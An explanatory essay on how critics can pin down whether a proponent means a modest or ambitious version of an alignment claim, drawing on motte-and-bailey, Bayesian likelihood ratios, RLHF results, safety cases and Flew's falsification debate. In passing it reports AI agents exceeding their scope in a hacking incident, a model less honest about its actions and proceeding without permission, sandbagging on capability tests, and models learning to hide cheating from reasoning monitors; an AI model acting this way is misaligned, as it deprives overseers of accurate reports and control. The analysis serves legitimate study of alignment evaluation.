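# Techniques for pinning down which version of an alignment claim a proponent defends

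## How one alignment claim comes to have two versions

AI alignment is the problem of getting artificial intelligence systems to do what people intend. An alignment claim is any statement that a method, an agenda or an argument shows something about whether AI systems will do so. Researchers, companies and critics make many such claims, for example that a training method works, or that no present method will hold once systems become powerful enough. Many of these claims have two versions. The ambitious version would matter most if true and is the hardest to defend. The modest version is easy to defend, and the ambitious version usually implies it. The same sentence can express both, so a regulator may take good evidence for the modest version as a reason to believe the ambitious one.

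Critics and reviewers have five ways to find out which version of a claim a proponent holds. They can ask what would count as success, what would count as failure, and what would change the proponent's mind. They can also ask for a forecast or a bet, or work with the proponent to find the question their disagreement depends on.

### Two readings of one sentence

One example of an alignment claim is "this training method aligns AI systems", where the method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model on people's judgements of its outputs. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how a team at OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into a more obedient model, InstructGPT. The team hired 40 contractors to write examples of good answers, then trained GPT-3 to imitate those examples. Next,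 the contractors ranked several outputs for the same prompt, and the team trained a separate "reward model" to predict which output they would prefer. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its outputs scored higher with the reward model.

The sentence about this method has two readings:

- Modest: chatbots that companies train with RLHF today mostly do what their users intend.
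- Ambitious: that is true, and RLHF will also keep systems more capable than people safe.

The modest version had decent evidence from the start. The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 about 85% of the time, and they preferred even an InstructGPT model with a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters. On tasks where the answer should contain only what the prompt supplied, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It still invented facts and missed instructions. Ouyang and colleagues claimed only to have fitted the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and themselves, and they disclaimed any broader notion of human values.

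The word "chatbots" matters in the modest version. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, points to the 2026 hacking of the company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. The evaluation organisation METR called it a "misalignment incident". One agent described the break-in in its own messages as outside the intended scope, but carried on. A proponent who writes "AI systems" but means chatbots is defending a narrower claim than the one written.

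The ambitious version is also a serious position. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) set out three scenarios for how hard alignment might be, and in the optimistic one RLHF and a related method are "already largely sufficient for alignment". Anthropic did not endorse that scenario, but considered a wide range of scenarios plausible. The question is still in dispute. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a researcher judges it increasingly unlikely that pretraining on bulk text produces a misaligned model. The same researcher had earlier estimated a 20 to 25% chance of catastrophe from reinforcement learning on long tasks selecting for misaligned agents.

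The ambitious version includes the word "also" so that it covers both present and future systems, and therefore implies the other version. A claim about future systems alone would not necessarily imply one about present systems, because Anthropic expects some safety methods to work only on large models.

Pessimists' claims can also have two versions. "RLHF does not align AI systems" can mean that today's chatbots still make up facts, which nobody disputes, or that RLHF will fail to control systems more capable than people. A critic who lists chatbot errors has defended only the first, weaker version.

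### Motte-and-bailey

Nicholas Shackel's *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology* (2005) gives the best-known description of how people exploit such pairs, comparing the tactic to the defence of a medieval castle. The defenders prefer to live in the bailey, an area of pleasant land that is hard to hold. When attacked, they retreat to the motte, a dank stone tower on a mound that is easy to defend, and they return to the bailey once the attackers give up. Similarly, the proponent of a motte-and-bailey doctrine promotes the ambitious version of a claim, retreats to the modest version when challenged, and returns to the ambitious one afterwards.

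The simplest case is a single ambiguous sentence that can be read as either a trivial truth or an exciting falsehood. Shackel calls this a Troll's Truism, in which the true reading makes the false one seem credible. His example is the claim that reality is socially constructed. When pressed on it, the literary theorist Stanley Fish replied that of course the world is real, and that people construct only the vocabularies they use to describe it.

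Shackel later objected to readers who treated a motte-and-bailey doctrine as a fallacy or a kind of equivocation. A fallacy is a bad argument, and equivocation changes a word's meaning midway, whereas a doctrine is a body of propositions. It can have both a motte and a bailey even when every sentence in it is clear. Someone commits a fallacy when they offer arguments for the motte as if they were arguments for the bailey.

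The two versions of an alignment claim can each be unambiguous. Suppose a laboratory's technical paper reports a study in which users preferred its new model, and its chief executive tells an interviewer that the laboratory knows how to make superhuman systems safe. Defining "aligns" would not help here. A critic has to ask which of the two statements the study supports.

Parts of Shackel's original account apply poorly to alignment claims. He wrote about doctrines whose ambitious part he took to be false, and he held that the diagnosis is fatal to them. Nobody has shown that the ambitious version of the RLHF claim is false, so catching a proponent in a retreat discredits the defence but leaves the claim open. The diagnosis also requires what Shackel calls "systematic vacillation". Someone who gives up the ambitious version under criticism and stays with the modest one has changed position,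 which is a legitimate response to criticism.

Most people know the idea from the blogger Scott Alexander. His *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte* describes a speaker who makes a bold claim, retreats to a weaker one when challenged, and later returns to the bold one. In one of his examples, some people predict a "singularity" with certainty because technology will surely become unimaginably different, then use the word for a specific scenario of runaway machine intelligence that needs far more evidence.

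### Three causes of double meaning

Alexander's story fits strategic retreat, in which a proponent gains from the ambitious version and falls back on the modest one. In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) argue that the word "alignment" lends itself to this. To the public, it suggests moral harmony between machines and human values. In technical work, it usually means a narrow proxy, such as a model of people's preferences. A developer can benefit from the public sense while being accountable only for the technical one. They argue that incentives rewarding the grander reading are enough to produce this, even if nobody intends to deceive. Their discussion of alignment shows that developers have the opportunity and a motive to do this, but it doesn't measure how often they do.

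Another cause is honest vagueness, which is common in a young field. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of 172 papers, found definitions of value alignment that were diverse, often shallow and in some papers missing. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) explain part of this confusion in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*. Alignment is a relation, so a speaker has to say what is aligned and to what. They find three common answers: that a system reliably does the tasks its developers intend, that its deployment does not worsen society, and that a very powerful future system does not pursue goals that lead it to take over. They classify InstructGPT as work on reliable task performance. But the phrase "AI alignment" first appeared around 2016 in research on takeover, and other researchers adopted it later. A reader from the older tradition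 can therefore mistake a claim about reliable task performance for the more ambitious claim about preventing takeover.

The remaining cause is that different members of a group hold different versions of the claim. *Motte/bailey doctrine is often a byproduct of distributed argumentation* describes an online argument in which some people defend a bold claim, others defend a safe one, and others defend slight variants of each. An opponent who answers them all at once seems to face a single speaker who keeps changing position. In *Mob and Bailey*, the pseudonymous writer Screwtape (2023) shows the same effect in a dialogue where "Bob" seems to swing between reasonable and outrageous positions, until the reader learns that someone called Bella said two of his five lines.

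An accusation of motte-and-bailey is unfair to an honestly vague writer, because it alleges a retreat from a position the writer never took. It is also unfair to someone who has consistently made the modest claim while others in his group made the bold one, and it is close to impossible for him to answer. *Against accusing people of motte and bailey* describes how, if he quotes years of modest statements by his own side, the accuser replies that these are just the motte. The accuser can also usually find somebody who did make the bold claim.

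Shackel, however, later clarified that his target is a doctrine. He therefore thinks it fair to criticise different people who all declare for it, because those who defend the modest part help shield those who promote the ambitious part. That seems right about doctrines, but it does not show what any one adherent believes. Screwtape advises picking one person, asking what specific thing that person believes, and ignoring everyone else until the conversation is over. This works less well when the claim belongs to a company, since one employee's answer does not bind the firm. In all of these cases, though, asking for a specific belief has an advantage over making an accusation, because the asker does not have to guess at motives.

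### When an observation separates the versions

"Ambitious or modest?" is a badly posed choice, because anyone who holds the ambitious version holds the modest one as well. The live alternatives are "ambitious" and "modest-only", the state of affairs in which the modest version is true and the ambitious version false. An observation E separates them only if P(E | ambitious), the probability of seeing E if the ambitious version is true, differs from P(E | modest-only). The likelihood ratio expresses the difference:

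likelihood ratio = P(E | ambitious) / P(E | modest-only)

By Bayes' theorem, the odds of ambitious against modest-only after observing E are the prior odds multiplied by this ratio. If the ratio is 1, E doesn't change the odds, however impressive it is.

In 2022, contractors preferred InstructGPT's outputs to GPT-3's 85% of the time. We would expect an equally strong preference whether RLHF will keep superhuman systems safe or only works on chatbots. The likelihood ratio between the two versions is therefore about 1, so the result gives little reason to favor either.

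A result that establishes the modest version of a claim can mislead because it also raises the probability of the ambitious version. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone starts with a 10% probability that the ambitious version is true, 50% that only the modest version is true, and 40% that neither is. An experiment then establishes the modest version beyond doubt, with a result that is equally likely whether or not the ambitious version is true. The 40% falls to zero, the ambitious version rises to about 17%, and modest-only rises to about 83%. A proponent can truthfully report support for the ambitious version, but the odds between the two are still one to five. Some proponents probably begin to drift from the modest version to the ambitious one in this way, without being dishonest.

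An observation can distinguish the two versions only if they predict it with different probabilities. Suppose researchers use RLHF on problems so hard that the human raters can no longer tell good answers from bad ones, but the researchers have an independent answer key. Suppose also that the model has a 0.9 probability of still giving correct answers, and not merely persuasive ones, if the ambitious version is true, and a 0.45 probability if only the modest version is true. If the model gives correct answers, the likelihood ratio is 2, and a person who began at odds of one to four (20% for the ambitious version) moves to one to two (33%). If the model fails, the ratio is 0.1/0.55, or about 0.18, and the 20% drops to about 4%. The proponent and critic may disagree about the 0.9 and the 0.45, but they are then disagreeing about specific probabilities.

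The same ratio determines how much a request can reveal about which version a person believes. Someone who believed the ambitious version and someone who believed only the modest one both expected the contractors to like InstructGPT, so asking them about it would not have shown who believed which.

Anthropic raises a harder problem, which is that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. If so, good behaviour today has a likelihood ratio near 1, so it is very weak evidence for either view, whatever we ask of proponents. But if good behaviour is exactly as likely in both worlds, so is bad behaviour, because the two probabilities add up to one in each world, and a failure would not support pessimism either. A pessimist can reply that good behaviour is very slightly less likely in the pessimistic world, say 95% against 99%. Good behaviour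 is then almost worthless as evidence, while a failure favours pessimism by five to one. This position is coherent, but it is much more convincing if the pessimist states it before the failure.

### Four questions for any technique

Whether a request has pinned down a version depends on four things.

1. Does each permitted answer rule out a version? "Is RLHF useful for alignment?" fails, because a yes is open to everybody. "Do you expect RLHF alone to keep systems more capable than people safe?" passes: a yes is incompatible with holding modest-only, and a no with holding the ambitious version. Even "I don't know" is informative, since a person who gives that answer cannot go on asserting the ambitious version.

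2. Can the proponent answer in words that fit both versions? Ouyang and colleagues call their method "a promising direction for aligning language models with human intent", and a believer in either version could sign that. Nobody could stretch their remark about the preferences of a specific group so far.

3. Did the proponent or the critic write the answer? Proponents lean towards the version that is easiest to defend. Critics lean towards what Alexander calls the weak man, a position that somebody really holds but that does not represent the other side. An answer in the critic's words shows what the critic would accept, and it says nothing about the proponent's belief until the proponent adopts it.

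4. Is there a dated record? Großmann observes that if nobody fixes the intended behaviour in advance, almost any harm can later pass as "unintended", and he compares the law of negligence, which judges an act by what people could know at the time. Successes need the same protection, because a proponent can shrink the original promise to fit the result. A date also lets a critic distinguish the proponent who moved once, and learned something, from the one who keeps moving back.

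## Asking what would count as success

A success criterion is a result, stated in advance, that would show a claim or project has achieved what it promised. To get one, a critic can list the possible readings of the claim as numbered statements and ask the proponent to pick the strongest one they would defend. The critic has to ask for the strongest because the ambitious version usually implies the modest one, so the proponent could otherwise choose the safest statement and still assert the others later. The two then turn the chosen statement into a result that an outsider could check.

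### Listing the readings

For "RLHF aligns AI systems", the list might be:

1. Chatbots that companies train with RLHF mostly do what their users intend.
2. Agents that companies train with RLHF stay within their instructions on long tasks that nobody watches.
3. RLHF makes models answer correctly even when the human raters cannot check the answers.
4. RLHF alone will keep systems more capable than people safe.

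The list needs its middle statements because many people believe more than statement 1 but less than statement 4. If those were the only two options, they would have to accept a position they don't hold. A proponent may reject all four statements, but then has to write one that describes their own position.

Arne Naess, a Norwegian philosopher, described how to produce such a list in *Interpretation and Preciseness* (1953). He began with a vague sentence, wrote sharper versions of it, and then sharpened those. By his definition, one sentence is more precise than another if it excludes at least one reasonable reading of the other and introduces no new ones. The rule against new readings helps avoid attributing to proponents a claim they don't hold. For example, "RLHF gives AI systems perfect moral judgement" doesn't belong on the list because hardly anyone who makes the RLHF claim means that,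 even though it sounds like a sharper version.

Naess also distinguished sharpening a sentence from adding information to it. "RLHF aligned all four of our models last year" contains more information than "RLHF aligns AI systems", but "aligned" is just as ambiguous. He noticed that speakers have thought about what they mean only up to a point. If the critic keeps asking which of two readings the proponent meant, eventually the proponent will have had neither in mind. An honest proponent then answers "I hadn't decided", and the critic can ask them to decide.

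A list of readings doesn't show whether the two sides disagree about anything except a word. David Chalmers's test in *Verbal Disputes* (2011) is to ban the disputed word and see whether the two sides can still find a sentence, relevant to the original dispute, that one accepts and the other rejects. In one of his examples, taken from William James, a man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree stays between them. Two people who argue about whether the man goes "round" the squirrel agree about every movement, so banning "round" leaves them nothing to argue about.

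Suppose a proponent and a critic of RLHF agree not to use the word "align". If they were only arguing about whether the word fits a chatbot that sometimes invents facts, their dispute is over. But if the proponent says that raters' approval will remain a good guide to correctness after the raters can no longer check the answers, and the critic denies it, they have a real disagreement about statement 3. They may have to ban other words too, because a replacement such as "intend" can be just as ambiguous. Chalmers also thought that some concepts are so basic that no simpler words for them exist, and his test does not work for those concepts.

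### Filling in the six parts

The chosen statement is still too loose to test. The proponent has to add the system, the property it should have, the threshold that counts as enough, the baseline, the conditions of the test, and the date by which the result should exist. With invented numbers, two criteria for the RLHF claim might look like this:

| Part | Criterion for the modest version | Criterion for the ambitious version |
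|---|---|---|
| System | A named chatbot, after RLHF | A named model, after RLHF, that outperforms its raters in the test subject |
| Property | The answer does what the user asked, in the judgement of people outside the company | The answer is correct, according to a key that neither the raters nor the developers have seen |
| Threshold | 90% of 1,000 answers | 95% of the answers that raters approve |
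| Baseline | The same model without RLHF, with a well-written prompt | The same model after training only to imitate experts |
| Conditions | Everyday requests | Problems on which the raters' own judgement is no better than chance |
| Date | End of 2027 | End of 2027 |

The model must also beat its baseline in both columns. A study in which ordinary users liked the chatbot's answers could meet the modest criterion but not the ambitious one, because everyday requests fall outside the ambitious criterion's conditions and users can like incorrect answers.

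Meeting the ambitious criterion would directly support statement 3 but would not prove statement 4, because a system could answer hard questions correctly and still misuse the access people give it. Nobody can test statement 4 directly until systems more capable than people exist. The criterion is useful anyway, because somebody who believes statement 4 should expect RLHF to meet it, while somebody who believes only statement 1 has no particular reason to.

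The choice of baseline can change how impressive a result looks. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, but that fell to about 71% when GPT-3's prompt included a few examples of good behaviour. They still preferred the model trained with RLHF, but prompting alone closed part of the gap.

However, a baseline is not enough by itself. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026), quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems on why the company cancelled the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and it would push ahead on tasks without asking permission. A rule that each model must be at least as well aligned as the last would have blocked this release, but it would also allow the release of a model slightly better than an unsafe predecessor.

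The threshold determines what a pass or a failure is worth. Suppose a model has a 0.95 probability of reaching a loose threshold of 70% if the ambitious version is true, and a 0.70 probability if only the modest version is true. For a strict threshold of 95%, let the probabilities be 0.60 and 0.10. Someone who starts at 20% for the ambitious version, against 80% for modest-only, would then move as follows:

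| Result | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 25% | 60% |
| Failure | 4% | 10% |

A proponent who insists on the loose test gains little support for the claim by passing it, and failing it comes close to refuting the claim. Passing the strict test can persuade a sceptic, and failing it does less damage because even a good method might fall short.

### What it would take to solve alignment

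"This would solve the alignment problem" is an especially hard claim to turn into a criterion. Carlsmith, in his 2025 essay *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, offers four conditions:

- **Safety:** people avoid a "loss of control", in which AI systems that seek power against the intentions of their users and designers become the dominant actors on the planet.
- **Benefits:** people gain access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI, meaning AI that is vastly better than any human expert at basically every cognitive task.
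- **Creation:** somebody builds superintelligent AI agents.
- **Elicitation:** people become able to use those agents' main beneficial abilities safely.

The conditions exclude several outcomes that a proponent might call a solution. If nobody builds superintelligent agents, humanity has only "avoided" the problem, even if it gets the benefits in some other way. If people build them but can safely use them only for, say, mathematics research, they have "handled" it. If people stay safe by giving up the main benefits, the result is a "costly non-failure". Carlsmith would accept a costly non-failure if necessary, and he wants all these options considered. But a proponent whose method only keeps a superintelligence confined cannot claim a solution in his sense.

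Carlsmith's standard is also weaker than the word "solve" suggests. It doesn't require a way to build still more powerful systems safely, or safety methods that let a developer keep up with its most reckless competitors. It also doesn't require AI systems that fully share human values, or permanent safety, or even safety for the next few decades. Carlsmith acknowledges that one developer could solve the problem in his sense while a rogue system from somewhere else was about to take over. So anyone who concludes from "alignment is solvable" that the danger will pass has assumed at least one extra condition.

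These conditions help establish what a proponent means, but they are less useful for testing whether the proponent is right. They give no date and only a rough threshold for "main benefits," and nobody can observe Creation or Elicitation until superintelligent agents exist.

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, with the goal of solving the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence within four years. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had already secured. OpenAI said that solving the problem included convincing the machine learning and safety community that it was solved. It also took a position on the RLHF claim, saying that people cannot reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves, so existing alignment techniques would not scale to superintelligence.

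Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work into other groups. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received the promised computing power. The four years end in July 2027. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, OpenAI wrote of the models it was then training that "we cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". Those models are weaker than the superintelligence in the original goal, so the goal looked far from met with eight months left.

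Without the date, OpenAI could describe the same situation as steady progress. But the criterion's threshold was weak. The announcement outlined a research plan without naming a result that would show the core challenges were solved, and it left that judgment to a community that disagrees about what alignment is.

### Splitting a large claim into smaller ones

Large alignment claims often rest on several smaller ones, only some of which may have good evidence. *Natural Abstractions* (2023), by Leon Lang, Erik Jenner and Lawrence Chan, addresses this problem in reviewing John Wentworth's research agenda. Wentworth's central idea is that the world makes some concepts, such as "tree", natural to use, so very different minds will arrive at them. If he is right, researchers might find human concepts inside an AI system and use them to direct it.

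The reviewers separated the agenda's claims into those about whether different minds converge on similar concepts, how to describe such concepts mathematically, and how the description would help with alignment. Then they checked what the agenda's theorems proved. One of them, the Telephone Theorem, concerns information passed along a chain of intermediate variables, as in the children's whispering game. In the limit of a very long chain, the only information that survives is what every link conserves perfectly. This supports the mathematical description, in which a natural concept summarises whatever stays relevant far away. It doesn't show that humans and neural networks will learn the same concepts, and the reviewers found no theorem that did. They also pointed out that real chains are finite and conserve information only approximately.

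Someone who asked only whether the agenda "has theorems" would correctly hear that it does, and might then assume the theorems prove the claim about human and machine minds. Asking which numbered claim each theorem proves prevents this mistake.

Engineers do something similar with a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines as an organised, evidence-based case that a system is safe enough to deploy in a given way. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace the practice to safety-critical industries and say the debate about using it for frontier AI is only just beginning. A safety case can serve as a success criterion if the developer says beforehand what the argument must establish. The definition requires the developer to name the system and the conditions of deployment, but the developer still has to set a threshold for "safe enough".

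The conditions for success can exclude weak evidence in advance. When Anthropic sketched safety cases for a hypothetical future model, it assumed that the developers could not rule out that the model was deliberately underperforming on capability tests. Under that assumption, a low score on a test of dangerous abilities does not show that the model lacks them.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard. According to Bu Shuqing's report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, a second person looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent, which the training team has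 to answer. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist can each veto the run. OpenAI should have a plan ready to pause all affected training if someone later discovers a problem that could invalidate the case.

The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not the deployment of a finished model. A successful case would show only that one training run was safe enough to continue, not that OpenAI can align systems more capable than people. Mowshowitz welcomed the guidelines but doubted that following all of them would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced systems.

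By November OpenAI had signed agreements with four outside assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, is to examine four claims, which Mowshowitz lists in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
2. Strong tests, including attempts to provoke subversion, do not elicit it.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
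4. The reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable.

Stating the four claims separately shows how much the first three depend on the last. If models could hide the reasoning behind subversion, finding no attempts in the company's records would be weak evidence that there were none. A reader would not see this dependence in a single claim that OpenAI's models "are not subversive". The four claims are still incomplete as success criteria because neither "strong" nor "detectable" has a threshold.

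### The same request to pessimists

Pessimists' claims can also lack a threshold for success. The philosophy paper *AI Survival Stories* claimed to raise "significant challenges" to several accounts of how humanity might survive extremely powerful AI. In one account, humanity survives because destroying it would not promote the systems' goals. The paper never defined "significant challenge", which could mean any consideration that ought to worry an optimist or an argument that makes optimism unreasonable. Few optimists would deny that challenges of the first kind exist.

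Svarc therefore had to set a standard himself in *Defending Alignment*, a reply in the journal *Philosophy of AI*. The paper he was answering had called the probabilities of a "strong optimist" unjustified, and from this he inferred what its challenges were meant to achieve. He then asked whether each argument rationally required a large drop in confidence that AI systems' goals would keep them from destroying humanity, and whether it made the strong optimist's confidence unreasonable. He argues that none of the paper's four arguments does so.

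One claim is that power helps with almost any goal, so capable AI systems will tend to seek it. Svarc replies that this does not settle how much power a system would want, or what it would give up to get it. A father needs some power to look after his children, but more power is not always in his interest. To challenge the optimist, the paper needed the much stronger claim that, for a wide range of goals, an AI system's best option is to pursue power even if this destroys humanity. The paper did not defend that claim.

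Svarc finds a similar gap in the paper's case against RLHF. The paper cited a spreadsheet of alignment failures, but half of the examples are older than RLHF, and many do not involve reinforcement learning. A critic who had named the system in advance would have had to leave those examples out.

He leaves "significant" somewhat vague too, which weakens his standard, as he partly admits. Because he wrote the standard himself, the paper's defenders can say they meant something milder. That reply would at least settle which version they hold.

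### Objections to the request

Even a low criterion for success is informative, because it shows how much the proponent is willing to defend. Proponents can choose one that the modest version of their claim would meet, but this becomes a problem only if they later cite that success as evidence for the ambitious version. The critic can then quote the criterion back to them.

A criterion that looks strict but measures the wrong thing is harder to deal with. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, examined the policies in which AI companies say when they will scale up their models, mainly the first version of Anthropic's. She objected that these policies set numerical thresholds without rigorous justification. She also doubted how far red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, can show that a model is safe. A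 model may resist 99% of attacks because it is robust or because the testers didn't think of better attacks. So a critic should ask what number the proponent chose and why.

Another objection is that a criterion tends to stop being a good measure once people aim at it, as Goodhart's law predicts. With AI systems, the training process can aim at it too. Suppose a developer promises that a monitor reading the model's written reasoning will find no plans to cheat. If training penalises such plans, the model may learn to cheat without writing them down. The monitor will then find nothing, and the criterion will be met even though the model still cheats. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's guidelines address this by hiding the model's reasoning from the automated graders used in training. A secret answer key, as in the ambitious RLHF criterion, works on the same principle. Neither safeguard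 helps much if researchers keep trying new versions of a method until one passes, so the criterion should also limit the number of attempts.

The most fundamental objection is that "solving alignment" is not a single achievement. The essay *Why “Solving Alignment” Is Likely a Category Mistake* compares alignment to parenting, marriage and relations between states, which people have to keep managing because both sides change. It also asks whom a system should be aligned to, since users, shareholders, voters and developers want different things. A commenter replied that an automated system that was generally competent at managing such a relationship would deserve to be called the solution.

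The objection is right about any criterion that a single result would satisfy permanently, but a criterion can also cover an ongoing condition. For example, a regulator can require a bank to hold enough capital at the end of every quarter, even though no bank is made solvent once and for all. Similarly, an alignment proponent could promise that in each quarter until 2030, outside auditors will find no deployed agent that knowingly exceeded its instructions and caused serious damage. Whom the system serves is part of the property being claimed. In this example, it serves whoever gave the instructions, and critics can dispute that choice.

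### How the request does on the four questions

Asking for the strongest statement a proponent would defend rules out some versions of the claim, as the first of the four questions requires. Someone who picks the statement about chatbots can no longer assert the one about superhuman systems. A success criterion alone may not do this. OpenAI could complete a sound safety case for a training run whether or not its methods would work on far more capable models, so the case wouldn't show what the company believes about those models.

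Several of these criteria still contain terms that fit both versions: "main benefits", "core technical challenges", "safe enough", and "significant". Each uses an adjective where a threshold should be, so the gap is fairly easy to spot.

The examples differ in who set the standard for success. Carlsmith and OpenAI each set their own. Svarc and the reviewers of natural abstractions wrote standards for other people, who aren't committed to them until they accept them. OpenAI has a different problem, because its own staff write the safety case and its own executives approve it. Apollo's involvement should help a little. Apollo plans to publish two reports, including the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because the finding is unfavourable.

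All of these proponents left a written record, but only OpenAI's Superalignment goal had a deadline, and even OpenAI said little about what it would conclude if it missed that deadline. It hoped that its findings would at least help others plan if it lacked high confidence in its solutions.

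## Asking what would count as failure

A failure condition is a result, stated in advance, that would lead a proponent to withdraw a claim or count a project as failed. It needs its own threshold, separate from the success criterion, because narrowly missing a target is weak evidence against most claims. The proponent also has to say what they would give up if a result fell below that threshold, because even a bad miss does not show what went wrong.

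The ambitious criterion for RLHF required 95% of the answers that raters approved to be correct, on problems too hard for the raters to judge. A model that scored 90% would miss the target, but hardly anyone would conclude that RLHF had failed. Suppose the proponent adds that a score below 70% would count as failure. With the same invented probabilities as before, someone who starts at 20% for the ambitious version would move as follows:

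| Score | Probability if the ambitious version is true | Probability if modest-only is true | New probability of the ambitious version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | 0.60 | 0.10 | 60% |
| 70% to 95% | 0.35 | 0.60 | 13% |
| Below 70% | 0.05 | 0.30 | 4% |

A score in the middle range counts against the ambitious version, but a reasonable proponent could keep defending it. A proponent could also make the condition almost useless by setting the failure threshold at 5%, because nobody expects a score that bad on either version. So the critic should ask how likely the failing result is if the claim is false. In this test, that probability is only 30%, so the ambitious version could easily be false without producing a failing result.

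### What the failure would count against

Suppose the model scores 60%. That could count against any of four things:

- **The training run:** the raters were careless, or the code had a bug.
- **The method:** RLHF in its present form does not produce correct answers when raters cannot check them.
- **The project:** the team should stop working on this.
- **The thesis:** people cannot use their own judgement to train systems that know more than they do.

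A team may end a project because a rival approach looks better, and still believe the thesis behind it. If nobody settles beforehand which results would count against the thesis, the proponent can blame every bad result on the training run, and the critic can treat every bad result as a refutation.

Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* attributes the misbehaviour of current systems mainly to the way developers grade hard-to-check tasks during reinforcement learning, which gives models poor incentives. It also describes systems that barely seem to try on tasks that are very hard to check. Other remedies, such as training a model's character, have not fixed the problem in practice. But the essay leaves open how much of the problem would remain if developers perfected the incentives in their current training environments. That result would help show whether the grading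 or something deeper was at fault. A proponent of reinforcement learning can say in advance which result would make them give up the method.

### The invisible gardener

The best-known request for a failure condition comes from the philosophy of religion. In *Theology & Falsification* (1950, reprinted 1971), Flew, Hare and Mitchell debated whether a sentence such as "God loves us" asserts anything if believers let nothing count against it.

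Antony Flew told a story about two explorers who find a clearing full of flowers and weeds. One believes that a gardener tends it. They keep watch and see nobody, so the believer suggests that the gardener is invisible. They put up an electric fence and patrol with bloodhounds, but nothing touches the fence and the dogs stay quiet. The believer then says that the gardener is also intangible, scentless and silent. The other explorer asks how such a gardener differs from no gardener at all. Flew called this repeated qualifying of a claim "death by a thousand qualifications".

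Flew argued that to assert something is to deny its opposite, so whatever would count against an assertion is part of what the speaker denies. On this view, a speaker who would let nothing count against a sentence denies nothing, and so asserts nothing. Flew asked his fellow philosophers what would have to happen to disprove God's love or existence.

In Philosophy Now's *Theology and Falsification A Golden Jubilee Celebration*, Flew recalls why he framed this as a question. He first read the paper at the Socratic Club, where discussions had become sterile confrontations between logical positivists, who held that claims about God have no literal meaning, and opponents who found that conclusion intolerable. A question lets the believer say what the claim means.

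An alignment claim can shrink as its proponent qualifies it. "RLHF aligns AI systems" becomes a claim about chatbots, then about chatbots on ordinary requests, then about ordinary requests with careful raters. Each qualification may be reasonable, and the proponent usually stops while a modest claim remains. A critic who writes down each qualification as it is made can at least see how much of the original claim is left.

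R. M. Hare conceded Flew's argument and said that religious belief was not an assertion at all. He described a lunatic who is convinced that all the dons at Oxford want to murder him. His friends introduce him to the kindest dons they can find, and he replies each time that the kindness is only cunning. Nothing a don could do would count against his view, yet he clearly differs from people who trust dons. Hare called such an attitude a "blik" and said that sane people have one too, such as a driver's trust in the steel of the steering column, which no finite number of safe journeys can justify.

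Some pessimists suspect that an AI system behaves well only because it is hiding its goals until it has more power. This resembles the lunatic's reply, but a pessimist could say that the suspicion would weaken if researchers learned to read a model's plans and found no deception, or if models behaved just as well when they had strong evidence that nobody was watching. The suspicion is a blik only if the pessimist would dismiss these results too. An optimist who calls every incident a bug also has a blik. *Flew's Response to Hare* adds that an explanation must show why one thing happened and not another. "The model is pretending" explains good behaviour only if the speaker can say what a model that wasn't pretending would have done differently.

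Basil Mitchell disputed Flew's picture of the believer with a story about a partisan in a wartime resistance. The partisan meets a stranger who says he commands the resistance and asks for trust, whatever happens. Later the stranger sometimes helps the resistance, and is sometimes seen in police uniform handing its members over to the occupiers. The partisan keeps believing in him, admitting that the stranger's behaviour counts against this belief but not letting it count decisively. The partisan refuses to answer when his friends ask what the stranger would have to do to change his mind.

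Mitchell thought nobody could say in advance how long the partisan's trust remains reasonable. It depends on how strong his original reasons were and whether he takes the bad evidence seriously or dismisses it. This is a fair defence of some alignment proponents. A researcher with a strong theoretical argument need not drop it after one bad experiment, and may honestly not know how many it would take. But the partisan risks mostly his own life and his friends', and they can leave. A company that asks a regulator to accept its safety method is asking other people to bear the risk, which makes refusing to say what would count as failure much harder to justify.

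Mitchell's distinction also shows that Flew's question combines two questions. A critic can ask which results would count as evidence against the claim, and which would be enough to refute it. A proponent who cannot answer the second question can usually answer the first.

### Why one failed prediction rarely forces a withdrawal

Believers kept looking for ways around Flew's demand. *Faith—and Faith in Hypotheses* (2008) discusses J. F. Miller, who argued in 1969 that "God loves mankind" expresses a first principle of a whole world view, so no conditions could make it false. Scientists also protect their basic principles, as the philosopher Imre Lakatos described in *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1970), so Miller may not be asking for a special exemption.

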